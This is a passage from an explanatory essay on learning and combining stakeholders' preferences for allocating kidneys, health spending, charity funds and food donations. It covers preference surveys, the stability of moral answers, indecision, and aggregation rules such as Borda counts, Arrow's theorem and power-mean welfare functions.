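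| Criterion | Transplanted patients | Dialysis patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tissue and blood match | 14.74 | 12.62 |
| Medical urgency | 11.83 | 9.77 |
| Time on the waiting list | 10.91 | 11.38 |
| Number of organs needed | 8.45 | 2.23 |
| First or later transplant | 1.00 | 4.46 |

Both groups of patients had the same top three criteria but differed sharply on the last two in the table. Transplanted patients placed much more importance on whether someone needs more than one organ, such as a kidney and a pancreas. Dialysis patients placed more importance on whether someone has already had a transplant. Transplanted patients have a reason to treat that criterion as less important, since they might one day need another kidney.

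This evidence is suggestive at best. The dialysis patients met separately, in groups of six, five and two, and a criterion that nobody in a group mentioned scored zero for everyone in it. If a couple of groups never discussed patients who need two organs, that could explain most of the gap between 8.45 and 2.23. The only two participants who needed both a kidney and a pancreas were also among the transplanted patients. Still, five of the 23 criteria showed statistically significant differences, and chance alone would produce about one.

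Most patients agreed in principle that younger patients should come first, but a few older people on dialysis said they would not let a younger person who had waited less time get a kidney before them. The patients' answers depended on whether they imagined themselves as the one who would lose out.

The Israeli survey suggests that people's interests don't reliably predict their answers. Israel gives registered organ donors extra priority for a transplant, yet 43.2% of the registered donors surveyed chose donor status as the *least* important criterion, almost the same as the 43.9% of all respondents who did so. Perhaps this is because most registered donors never expect to need a kidney. An organiser has to test for differences between groups instead of assuming that they exist.

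### Should patients or the public score states of health?

Health economists have argued about a similar problem for decades. Many health systems compare treatments using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. Each state of health gets a score on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Multiplying the score by the number of years a person spends in that state gives the number of QALYs. To get the scores, researchers can ask members of the public to rate states of health they imagine being in, or ask people to rate the states they are actually in.

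Suppose the public scores life on dialysis at 0.5 and dialysis patients score it at 0.7. A transplant that gives a dialysis patient ten years of full health, instead of ten years on dialysis, gains 5 QALYs by the public's scores and 3 by the patients'. A drug that keeps someone alive on dialysis for ten extra years gains 5 QALYs by the public's scores and 7 by the patients'. The two treatments are equally valuable by the public's scores, but the drug is more than twice as valuable by the patients'.

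Patients' scores tend to be higher than the public's. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the arguments in 82 publications. The main argument for using patients' scores is that patients know what their condition is like. Healthy people have only a short description of it, tend to focus on what illness takes away, and often underestimate how well they would adapt. Supporters of using the public's scores reply that patients may have lowered their expectations or forgotten what full health is like. They add that taxpayers fund the system, and that patients have an interest in making their own treatment look valuable.

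National agencies have reached different conclusions. The Swedish agency that decides on drug subsidies prefers scores from people with the condition. Its English counterpart, NICE, uses the public's. In August 2026 NICE confirmed a change to newer scores, again based on the British public's answers, according to ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*. (ABPI is the British drug industry's trade body.)

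An operation's measured benefit can change substantially depending on whose values are used to score health. Vogl, Wilkesmann and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of preoperative patient characteristics on the cost-effectiveness*, followed 292 people who had a hip replacement at a Munich hospital. The patients described their mobility, pain and other problems before the operation and six months afterwards. The researchers converted these descriptions into scores using two sets of values, one from members of the British public who had judged imagined health states and the other from Germans who had rated their own health.

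| | British public, imagined states | Germans, own health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gain per patient | 5.95 QALYs | 4.05 QALYs |
| Cost of each QALY gained | €1,300 | €1,908 |
| Average gain, 14 patients with the worst hips | 12.40 QALYs | 6.49 QALYs |
| Average gain, 77 patients with milder problems | 3.28 QALYs | 2.79 QALYs |

The patients, operations and costs are the same in both columns, but the average benefit is 47% larger with the British values than with the German ones. The British values also strengthen the case for treating the patients with the worst hips first. Those patients gain nearly four times as much as patients with milder problems when benefit is measured with the British values, compared with a little over twice as much with the German values.

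The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who is asked, because the two sets of values also came from different countries and different kinds of question. The British respondents had traded length of life against quality, while the Germans had marked a point on a scale. Hip replacement is also such good value that no health system would refuse to fund it on either figure. The choice would matter more for a treatment near the limit of what a system will pay. *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation* also points out that the gap between imagined and experienced scores differs between mental and physical health, so the effect of the choice varies by illness.

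Helgesson and colleagues object that the two sides are often answering different questions. The taxpayer's argument is about who should influence spending, while the patient's is about how bad an illness is. A taxpayer can have the right to decide how much to spend on blindness without knowing what blindness is like. On how bad an illness is, the review tentatively favours patients because they are better informed.

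This distinction suggests that patients could report how good or bad each outcome is, while the wider public could decide how to share benefits among patients. That would use patients' knowledge without asking them to judge their rivals' claims. But it assumes that how bad an illness is doesn't depend on anyone's preference for avoiding it. If the scores patients report are themselves preferences, we still have to decide whose preferences to use. Many survey questions also combine the two issues. Someone choosing between two patients has to judge both how much each would benefit and who has the stronger claim, but gives only one answer.

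### A charity that asked people like its recipients

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, had to decide who should set its "moral weights", the values it gives to outcomes so that it can compare programmes that save lives with programmes that raise incomes. The unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. For several years GiveWell used the median of its staff's opinions, but its staff knew little about the lives of the people the programmes served.

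It therefore paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes two kinds of question. In the first, respondents imagined a disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years, and said what they would pay for a medicine that reduced the risk to 15 in 1,000. The average for a child under five was about $204. Dividing that by the reduction in risk gives the implied value of preventing one death:

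$204 / 0.005 = about $40,800

The second kind of question offered respondents two programmes for their community. For example, one would save six children and give $1,000 to each of five families, and the other would save five children and give $1,000 to each of ten families.

| Source of the weights | Preventing the death of a child under five | Preventing the death of an older person |
| --- | --- | --- |
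| GiveWell's staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, payment for medicine | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choice of programmes | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell after the survey, 2019 | 100 | 100 |
| GiveWell, 2020 | 117 | 83 |

The respondents valued saving lives more highly, relative to money, than GiveWell's staff had. They also prioritised saving young children, whereas GiveWell had thought people might prefer to save adults, who care for others and earn money. Like the British non-claimants, GiveWell's staff had tried to take other people's interests into account but reached a different answer from the one those people gave.

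Even so, GiveWell had good reasons not to copy the survey's weights. Only about 34% of respondents correctly said that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than one of 2 in 1,000, and someone who confuses the two can't give a meaningful price for a small reduction in risk. IDinsight based its payment figures on the 62% who showed a basic grasp of the numbers. When choosing between programmes, 38% of respondents never chose cash over saving one more child, even at $10 million. Some said that life is sacred, and others may have wanted to avoid looking callous. Their refusals raised the average a great deal, but a fixed budget can't be allocated on the basis that no amount of money outweighs a life.

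GiveWell provisionally set both weights at 100, citing the survey and other arguments for giving more weight to health. This raised their average from 66 to 100, about halfway to the survey's lower set of figures. The change had little effect on GiveWell's recommended funding in 2019.

The following year, GiveWell wanted separate weights for each age, and it relied mainly on its donors. It asked about 70 of the largest which deaths they would rather prevent. Their answers made up 60% of the new age weights, and one staff member's earlier weights made up 10% (GiveWell, 2020). The remaining 30% came from the years of life lost with each death, partly as a stand-in for the earlier survey. That survey's results by age were too erratic to use. For example, they implied a far higher value for seven- and eight-year-olds than for children of six or nine.

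The donors' answers were easy to collect and distinguished between newborns and one-year-olds, which the survey had not done. But GiveWell (2025) acknowledges that these donors know little about recipients' lives and were not a diverse group, and it calls its whole approach unsatisfactory. IDinsight suggests in *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* that GiveWell may be among the most democratic private foundations in the world. That description fits the weight on lives relative to money better than it fits the age weights. GiveWell raised the weight on lives after the survey and did not ask donors about it, but in the age weights donors count for more than all other sources combined.

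Even the survey did not ask the people with the most at stake. Its respondents were similar to the charities' recipients but were not recipients themselves, and many of the people whose lives could be saved are small children. Adults in a village can say how much they would give to save a child, but *Beneficiary preferences* points out that weights based on those answers reflect the community's preferences, not the child's.

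In 2025 GiveWell paid for new pilot studies in Kenya and India that gave respondents better explanations and more time to think. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that the Kenyan results were broadly similar to those of 2019. About a quarter of respondents still said that no number of cash transfers could outweigh saving one more child. The refusals are therefore unlikely to be an accident of the first survey, and GiveWell has to decide how much to defer to people who reject the comparison its formula makes.

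### Which parts of the dispute evidence can settle

A survey can show whether groups disagree if it recruits enough people from each group. With a few extra questions, it can also test whether one group predicts another's answers. If outsiders predict well, the organisers can rely on them when the people most affected are hard to reach, but if they predict as badly as the non-claimants did, the organisers need to find those people.

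The next step is to check how much the group weights affect the decision. An agency can calculate its decision with claimants counting for 20%, 35% and 50%. If the same option wins each time, people who disagree about which group should count most can still agree on what to do. The food charity could have checked how many deliveries would change if the staff's share fell from 46% to 25%. Evidence could also show whether respecting donors' wishes raises the number of organs donated, and whether patients describe their illness more accurately than other people imagine it.

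But in the welfare example, the decision changes once claimants hold more than 39% of the weight, and further surveys can't show whether they should. Even if the agency knew both groups' views perfectly, it would have the same two averages and would still have to decide how much each should count. Predicting claimants' answers perfectly also wouldn't settle whether they are entitled to be asked. Someone who considers participation a right would want the agency to ask them even if it already knew their answers.

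Deciding the group weights democratically, as Bachmann and colleagues propose, still requires someone to choose who takes part in that decision and how much each of them counts. When participants in the food project proposed how much each group's vote should count, each participant had an equal say, but the charity's clients had none.

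## Whether people's answers are stable enough to learn from

Weighting the groups correctly achieves little if their members would give different answers next week. Every method that learns from answers assumes people have values and that their answers reveal them with modest error. The Bradley–Terry formula, for example, treats a person's weights as fixed.

Suppose someone gives a kidney to patient A on Monday but, shown the same two patients on Friday, gives it to patient B. They may have misread the screen, or picked at random because the choice was close. Or they may have decided that a patient's dependents shouldn't count. Asking again can reveal both noise and changes of mind, but it can't reveal whether someone who answers the same way every time is following a rule that no weighted sum can express.

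### The same patients, up to twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed online participants 60 pairs of imaginary kidney patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs, three meant to be easy and three hard, appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their attributes shuffled. The researchers analysed answers only from people who had answered at least half of the questions, which left 19 of 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

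In the second study, each repeated pair appeared twice per session. The patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight.

| Repeated pair | Split between the two patients | How often people gave their own usual answer | Average time, usual answer | Average time, other answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
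| Three easy pairs | At least 99% to 1% | 99.0% to 99.6% | | |
| Hard pair 1 | 63% to 37% | 85.8% | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| Hard pair 2 | 53% to 47% | 86.4% | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Hard pair 3 | 72% to 28% | 87.9% | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

People answered more consistently in the first study, giving their usual answer to the three harder pairs 90% to 95% of the time. But participants largely agreed on two of those pairs, so those two were not very hard.

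The third column makes people look more consistent than they are, because even someone who answered a pair twenty times by tossing a coin would give their "usual" answer about 59% of the time. For hard pair 2, the published average and spread imply that two of a participant's answers picked at random would conflict about one time in five. Only five of the 52 participants answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

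Pressing the wrong button explains little of this, because people in the second study had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't explain it either, since people took longer over their unusual answers. The number of attributes on which the patients differed also seems unimportant, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five.

The gap between the two patients' scores was a better predictor of stability. Boerstler and colleagues calculated it from weights fitted to each person's answers. On the hard pairs, people whose weights gave a larger gap answered more consistently (rank correlation 0.54). Participants didn't rate the difficulty themselves, and some of the correlation is built in because the weights came partly from the same repeated answers. Still, Bradley–Terry predicts this pattern, so much of the instability could be ordinary noise that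 the methods already allow for.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for deeper changes by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Linear models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 82.7% of pairs on average. Models of two different people agreed on 77.7%, so people seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. When the researchers simulated someone who applied one fixed rule without error, the models from different sessions agreed on 89.3%. They conclude that real participants changed how they decided from one session to the next.

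The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The simulated person never makes mistakes, but a real person with constant weights and ordinary noise in their answers would also fall short of 89.3%. The comparison with strangers is uneven too, because the models of different people learned from all of their sessions, while each model in the same-person comparison learned from at most 60 answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) say in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that many participants' weights in these data varied significantly between sessions. Some people probably did change their minds, but the data don't show how many.

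### How people say they decide

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans and asked them to explain their choices in two of the same hard pairs. In hard pair 2, patient A would gain 10 years, has one dependent and has waited 5 years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited 3 years. One participant chose B for the extra years of life. Another thought the advantages cancelled out and chose A for the longer wait. A third chose A because ten years could be long enough for a child to reach adulthood, and said they wouldn't sleep well after making the decision.

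Four participants awarded points. One of them counted three advantages for one patient and two for the other, and gave more weight to dependents and years of life. Eight let a single feature decide the hard cases, often after dismissing features on which the patients were close. Half the participants used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature non-linearly. For example, one thought it mattered whether a patient had dependents but not how many.

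Many participants, when shown five descriptions of how they might have decided, chose adding up weights as the closest. But they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. This mildly supports using linear models to summarise their decisions, though the participants' own explanations fit such models less well.

Four people changed their view of a feature while explaining it. One said that working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

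Four participants wanted more information about the patients. If a survey doesn't provide it, people have to guess, and their answers can change when their guesses do, even if their values stay the same. Including the information in the question would fix this.

Each interview covered only three choices, and people's explanations may not match what they do. The interviews are good evidence that people describe many ways of deciding, but weaker evidence of how common each one is.

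### When a consistent rule looks like noise

The fixed rule that Boerstler and colleagues simulated gives the kidney to the patient who has waited longer. If both patients have waited equally long, the one with more dependents gets it. Years of life, weight and working hours then break any remaining ties, in that order.

Linear weights can imitate this rule only if they are so lopsided that the smallest difference in waiting time, two years, outweighs the largest possible disadvantage on everything else. If we set the weights from the bottom of the list upwards, using the survey's scales, two years of waiting needs more than 720 times the weight of ten working hours. A program is unlikely to learn such weights from a few dozen answers, because few pairs set a slightly longer wait against the worst values of everything else.

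One interviewee described a more flexible rule, which no weights can imitate. Years of life came first, and dependents mattered only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means a difference of less than five years, and consider three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | 10 | 2 |
| Q | 14 | 1 |
| R | 18 | 0 |

P and Q are four years of life apart, so the respondent decides by dependents and chooses P. The respondent chooses Q over R for the same reason. But P and R are eight years apart, so the respondent decides by years of life and chooses R. Let y be the weight on a year of life and d the weight on a dependent. Choosing P over Q requires d > 4y, but choosing R over P requires 8y > 2d, or d < 4y, so no weights fit both choices.

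If this person answers the three questions equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry weights satisfy d = 4y. All three patients then get the same score, so the model predicts a 50% chance for every answer, even though the person would give identical answers in every session.

A yes-or-no feature for having dependents would be enough to represent the person who ignores how many dependents a patient has. It wouldn't help with the rule about close cases, because under that rule whether a patient's dependents matter depends on who the other patient is.

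*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns such transformations from the answers. It fits a curve for each feature, which can be a straight line, a step or something in between, and adds up the results. One feature can also change the curves of the others. In the model fitted to one participant's answers in the kidney data, having any dependents mattered far more than having a second one, and years of life counted only if the patient had no dependents.

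The method barely improved predictions for real participants. It correctly predicted 90% of their answers in both kidney studies, compared with 90% and 89% for linear models. The gain was larger on simulated people who used rules like those from the interviews, at 89% against 85%. Perhaps real people's rules are close to linear on most pairs, or perhaps people's inconsistency keeps either method from doing much better. The main benefit is that participants can look at the curves and say whether they match how they decide. The fitted models still give every patient a score, so they can't represent the circular choices between P, Q and R either.

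### Adaptive questions depend on the early answers

Programs that choose each question based on previous answers concentrate on close calls, which reveal the most about the weights. But people also contradict themselves most on these questions.

Keswani and colleagues tested two adaptive methods against random questions, using simulated people who changed their weights partway through a survey of up to 50 questions. With five features, the better, Bayesian method usually recovered. When people switched early to caring only about their top feature, it overtook random questioning within ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods did no better than random questioning for the rest of the survey, and sometimes did worse. Their earlier questions had focused on distinctions that mattered only under the abandoned weights.

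The adaptive Bayesian method's advantage also depended on the source of the noise. The method kept its advantage even with a lot of noise if people had fixed weights but made errors when comparing scores. It had almost no advantage if their weights varied from one question to the next.

The heart-transplant survey could be especially vulnerable to people changing their minds, because its program discards weights that conflict with earlier answers. If someone has worked out what they think by the twentieth question, their earlier answers may already have ruled out the weights that match their view. A few practice questions that don't count would be a simple precaution. Keswani and colleagues also suggest giving older answers less influence.

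### Allowing "I can't decide"

Some apparent instability arises because people have to answer survey questions even when they don't have an answer. In *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), 60 people had to choose between two kidney patients in each of 15 questions, while another 62 could also choose to flip a coin.

| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
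| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People who had to choose a patient picked the more popular one 83% of the time. In the second group, the figure was 89% if we ignore the coin flips and 77% if we split them equally, so neither method reproduces the forced result. If the two groups were otherwise alike, those who chose a coin flip would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time if forced to choose.

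One of the paper's examples suggests that forced choices can make a weak preference look strong. When two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most flipped a coin when that was an option. A program that learned from the forced answers would treat one extra drink a week as a nearly unanimous reason to deny someone a kidney.

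People also flip coins for different reasons. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several explanations to the answers of 106 people in a larger survey. The best fit was indecision between patients with similar scores for 29 people, indecision between two patients who both had strong claims for 22, and a neural network that does not explain their choices for another 30. This matters for the heart survey because its program treats "too close to call" as a sign that the two options have nearly equal scores. If a participant pressed that button because both options were appalling, the program would have discarded their real weights.

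*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) looked for signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in the 20 kidney interviews and found them in 18. It then simulated people who had to choose even when undecided. Some tossed a coin, some followed their most important feature, and some favoured the patient most like themselves. The learned weights were wrong by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. But choices made with those weights lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the value at stake on average, because moderately wrong weights usually still pick the best candidate or one nearly as good.

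In the worst single case, the loss was 17% to 39%, which matters to that patient even if the average loss is small. Favouring people like oneself caused the largest losses, both on average and in the worst case.

Letting the simulated people report indecision made learning much faster. At a moderate level of indecision, the error in the weights fell below 0.05 (the maximum is 2) after about 25 questions. With forced answers, it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as the program assumed. Discarding the undecided answers left an even larger error of 0.34. The simulated people reported indecision accurately, whereas real participants may say they are undecided to avoid thinking. The gains are still large enough to make the option worth including.

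### How far averaging and better questions help

The best defence of learning from unstable answers is that an objective only has to reflect the values of the group as a whole. Suppose 60 of 100 people favour patient A, 40 favour patient B, and each person mistakenly picks the patient they don't favour 14% of the time. A still gets about 57 votes. With enough people, A is practically certain to win.

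But as with predicted votes, errors don't cancel if one side makes more of them. Suppose 55 people slightly favour A and give the wrong answer 20% of the time, while 45 strongly favour B and give the wrong answer only 2% of the time. A gets about 45 votes and B about 55. A utilitarian might welcome this result, since B's supporters seem to care more, but it would break an agency's promise to give everyone an equal vote.

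Averaging people's answers doesn't correct for changes of mind that go in the same direction. If most people start out counting dependents and stop once they have thought about it, a survey of thousands will precisely measure a view that most of them would give up. Averaging also can't restore a preference that every fitted model leaves out, such as the preference for medium-sized charities in the food project.

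A change of mind may be an improvement. The participant who came to see working hours as a sign of quality of life had found a reason for the new answer, and it would be odd to give the earlier answer equal weight. Organisers are justified in replacing early answers with later ones only if the new view lasts and the person still accepts the reason for it. Boerstler and colleagues didn't ask participants for their reasons, so nobody can tell which of the changes they found were improvements.

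Another defence is that outcome-level questions may get steadier answers. Keswani and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that people's general values, such as putting equality before efficiency, are fairly stable, and that people waver mainly when applying them to cases. This is plausible, but choosing between two sets of six national statistics is also an unfamiliar task. The heart study reports that 75.8% of answers were predicted correctly, but this doesn't show whether answers are stable over time, because the figure didn't come from asking the same people again later. GiveWell's Kenyan surveys gave broadly similar overall results in 2019 and 2025, but individuals' answers may still be unstable.

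Outcome-level questions have a clearer advantage for people who care about the overall pattern. Suppose someone wants two charities to share two deliveries equally, but leans slightly towards charity X. If asked about each delivery separately, they may choose X both times. Flanigan and Si show that a program can fit such answers perfectly and give everything to X. The food project partly avoided this by including the time since each charity's last donation. Asking people how evenly donations should be spread would address the problem directly.

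### A retest that could settle the issue

To separate the causes of instability, researchers would need to ask people a set of questions, then repeat them after a few minutes and again after a month. They would also need to fit a model to the first set of answers.

| Cause | Repeat after minutes | Repeat after a month | Model fitted to the first answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random slips | Some answers differ | About as many differ | Predicts both repeats equally well |
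| Changes of mind | Few differ | More differ, mostly in the same direction for each person | Predicts the later answers worse |
| A rule the model can't represent | Few differ | Few differ | Fails on the same questions each time |

The second kidney study repeated its pairs both within and between sessions, so its data could provide a first version of this test for decision-level questions. A new study should give half of its participants decision-level questions and the other half outcome-level questions. The two kinds would have to be equally hard, since people answer easy questions consistently whatever the subject. Between sessions, a random half of each group should be asked to explain their choices. After the last session, all participants should see the answers on which they contradicted themselves and say which one they stand by. If people who had explained their choices mostly stood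 by their later answers, and repeated them a month later, that would be good evidence that people's revisions are improvements.

Finally, the researchers should run the allocation system with the weights from each session and count how many recipients change. In the heart simulation, the optimised policy beat the current one under almost any plausible weights, so even large shifts in people's answers would not change that result. But a small shift in the weight on distance could change which of the two charities receives the forty boxes of food.

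## Whether the combining rule changes who receives the resource

Even if everyone's answers were perfectly stable, someone would have to combine them, and reasonable ways of combining the same answers can send a resource to different people. Suppose a food charity can give a donated freezer to pantry A, B or C. Nine stakeholders score how good each choice would be:

| Stakeholders | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
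| A's five supporters | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B's two supporters | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| C's two supporters | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The charity could add up the scores. If it worries that some people use bigger numbers than others, it could first rescale each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting their lowest score and dividing by the gap between their lowest and highest. A's supporters then give B a score of (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.5, B's supporters give C 4/5 = 0.8, and C's supporters give B 1/10 = 0.1. The charity could also ignore the sizes of the scores and use a Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, or compare the pantries in pairs by majority vote.

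| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add the scores | 5×4 = 20 | 5×3 + 2×5 + 2×1 = 27 | 5×2 + 2×4 + 2×10 = 38 | C |
| Stretch, then add | 5×1 = 5 | 5×0.5 + 2×1 + 2×0.1 = 4.7 | 2×0.8 + 2×1 = 3.6 | A |
| Borda count | 5×2 = 10 | 5×1 + 2×2 + 2×1 = 11 | 2×1 + 2×2 = 6 | B |
| Majority comparisons | Beats B 5–4 and C 5–4 | Beats C 7–2 | Loses to both | A |

Majority voting and addition give different results because people have different amounts at stake. In a choice between A and C, each of A's supporters has 2 points at stake, each of B's has 4 and each of C's has 10. A wins by five votes to four, but if each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, C wins by 28 to 10. List cites a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that weighting votes this way maximises total utility when there are two options.

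### Does a point mean the same for everyone?

The charity can weight votes by stakes or add up scores only if it assumes that one person's point is worth as much as another's. Economists call this an interpersonal comparison of utility. The same scores could arise because C's two supporters run a kitchen whose clients will go hungry without the freezer, while A's supporters are drivers with a mild preference, or because C's supporters simply tend to give high scores.

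If C's supporters had used numbers a tenth as large (1 for C and 0.1 for B), the totals would be 20 for A, 25.2 for B and 20 for C, and B would win. A designer who controls the scale can therefore make any of the three pantries win under simple addition. Harsanyi's theorem, the main argument for adding utilities, does not determine which scale to use.

Stretching everyone's scores is an ethical choice, even though it can look like routine data cleaning. The charity divides the scores of A's supporters by 2 and those of C's supporters by 10, so a point from one of A's supporters becomes worth five times as much as a point from one of C's. This treats the difference between the best and worst option as equally important for everyone. List reports the philosopher Daniel Hausman's objection that, on such a scale, a modest person eating cheap food counts as exactly as well off as someone who finds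 only caviar satisfactory, which is not obviously fair.

Instead of stretching the scores, the charity could give people an equal say by rescaling each person's scores to add up to 1, much as the heart-transplant researchers did with their participants' weights. The totals are then 2.2 for A, 3.0 for B and 3.8 for C, so C wins again. This method leaves the score that A's supporters give C at 2/9, whereas stretching reduces it to zero.

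Which method is right depends on what the scores measure. If stakeholders are judging what would be fair to others, an equal say is easy to defend, because a taxpayer can have strong opinions about which pantry gets the freezer without relying on a pantry for food. If they are reporting their own needs, rescaling discards the most important information. In that case the charity would do better to measure something it can compare directly across households, such as how many days each goes without a proper meal.

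### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, because utility was "a psychic magnitude in his mind". He therefore asked in 1951 what a group could do with rankings alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that a rule for combining rankings might have to meet:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
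- It always produces a ranking of the options, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. (This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions.

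Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. In the freezer example, suppose one of A's supporters switches to ranking the pantries C, A, B. A still beats B by 5 to 4, and B beats C by 6 to 3, but C now beats A by 5 to 4. Whichever pantry gets the freezer, a majority would rather give it to another one.

The Borda count fails the independence condition. Suppose two of A's supporters move C above B but still rank A first. The scores become 10 for A, 9 for B and 8 for C, so A overtakes B even though nobody has changed how they rank A against B. A defender of the Borda count can fairly reply that placing C between A and B is indirect evidence of a strong preference for A over B. But pantry B's clients might find it odd to lose a freezer because of what people think of pantry C.

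The theorem shows that no rule can meet the conditions for every set of rankings, but a given rule may still work for a particular group. For example, List explains that majority voting never produces a cycle if the options lie along a line and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. A choice among different weights for distance, from low to high, might have this structure. A choice among pantries that differ in poverty, distance and size usually will not, though experiments suggest that deliberation can lead people to focus on a single dimension.

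Adding up scores on a common scale, where a point means the same for everyone, avoids the problem. It meets all five conditions, restated for scores instead of rankings. The totals always produce a ranking, an option that everyone prefers has a higher total, and nobody is a dictator. B's lead over A, 27 to 20, stays the same whatever anyone thinks of C.

But scores help only if they are comparable between people. Amartya Sen proved that the impossibility remains even when each person's scores accurately measure the strength of their preferences, if the scores have no common scale. For example, if A's supporters lower their score for C from 2 to 1, their stretched score for B rises from 0.5 to 0.67. This raises B's total from 4.7 to 5.5, above A's 5, so an opinion about C has again changed the order of A and B.

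### From the total to the worst-off person

Even with a common scale, the charity need not maximise the total. In an example from *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, one policy gives two people utilities of 3 and 0, and another gives them 1 each. The first policy has the higher total, but the second gives the worse-off person more.

A single formula, the power mean, covers both of these aims and many in between. For n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ, it is

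M = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the power mean is the average utility, which ranks options in the same order as the total. As p approaches 0, it becomes the nth root of the product of all n people's utilities, which economists call Nash welfare. As p falls without limit, it approaches the utility of the worst-off person. Lower values of p give more weight to people who are badly off.

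Applied to the freezer, the formula gives these results, with the winner in brackets:

| Aim | Original scores: A, B, C | Stretched scores: A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average (p = 1) | 2.2, 3.0, 4.2 (C) | 0.56, 0.52, 0.40 (A) |
| Root of the product (p = 0) | 0, 2.6, 3.3 (C) | 0, 0.41, 0 (B) |
| Worst-off person | 0, 1, 2 (C) | 0, 0.1, 0 (B) |

With the original scores, C wins for every value of p, so a utilitarian and someone who cares only about the worst off could agree on C. With the stretched scores, A wins on the average, but B wins once p falls below about 0.87, so even slight extra concern for the badly off changes the decision. Here the choice of scale matters more than the choice of welfare function, although philosophers and economists have argued far more about welfare functions.

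The table in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) links the two choices. It lists the welfare functions that remain possible under conditions like Arrow's if the rule must also treat everyone alike:

| What we can compare between people | Possible aims |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | None |
| Gains and losses | The total |
| Levels of welfare | The worst-off or the best-off person |
| Gains, losses and levels | The total, the worst-off or the best-off person |
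| All of these, with a true zero | The whole family, including the product |

The product depends heavily on what counts as zero. Four people score A at zero, so its product is zero no matter how much the other five would benefit. However, people's scores don't need a common unit. If one person multiplies all their scores by ten, every pantry's product also becomes ten times as large, and the order stays the same.

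A designer who has only rankings must still choose a welfare function. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) studies rules that, like the Borda count, award points for each place in a person's ranking. It proves that, for large groups whose utilities follow no systematic pattern, one of these rules does best on average for each fixed value of p, but the best points depend on p. The rule that maximises total utility on average gives each place the average utility that people get from the option they rank there. If utilities are spread evenly, these points fall in equal steps, as in the Borda count. As p falls, the best rule approaches one that gives a point to every option except a person's last choice. In simulations with 100 voters and 20 options, no standard set of points came close to the best result for every welfare function tested.

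### Can a program learn the aim from past decisions?

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* proposes inferring p, and how much each person counts, from a decision-maker's past decisions. Given everyone's utility for each option, the program looks for the value of p and the weights that best explain either the decision-maker's numerical ratings or their choices between pairs of options. The researchers prove that if the weights are known, the number of choices needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. If the program has to learn the weights too, the number needed grows slightly faster than the number of people.

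To test the method, they used the utility functions of 18 stakeholders in the food-donation project but invented the decision-maker. They set p to 2.72 for the ratings and −1.62 for the choices, picked random weights, and generated decisions with some errors. The program's estimates got closer to the true values with more data and fewer errors, though its estimates of p varied more when it learned from choices. The test shows that the method works if a decision-maker follows such a formula, but not what any dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue was trying to achieve.

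The method also needs utilities on a common scale before it starts. Suppose the charity gave the freezer to C. On the original scores, every value of p would lead to that choice, so it would give the program no information about p. On the stretched scores, no value of p would lead to C if everyone counts equally, so the program would have to treat the choice as a mistake or as a sign that the charity favoured certain people.

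### Sharing a series of decisions

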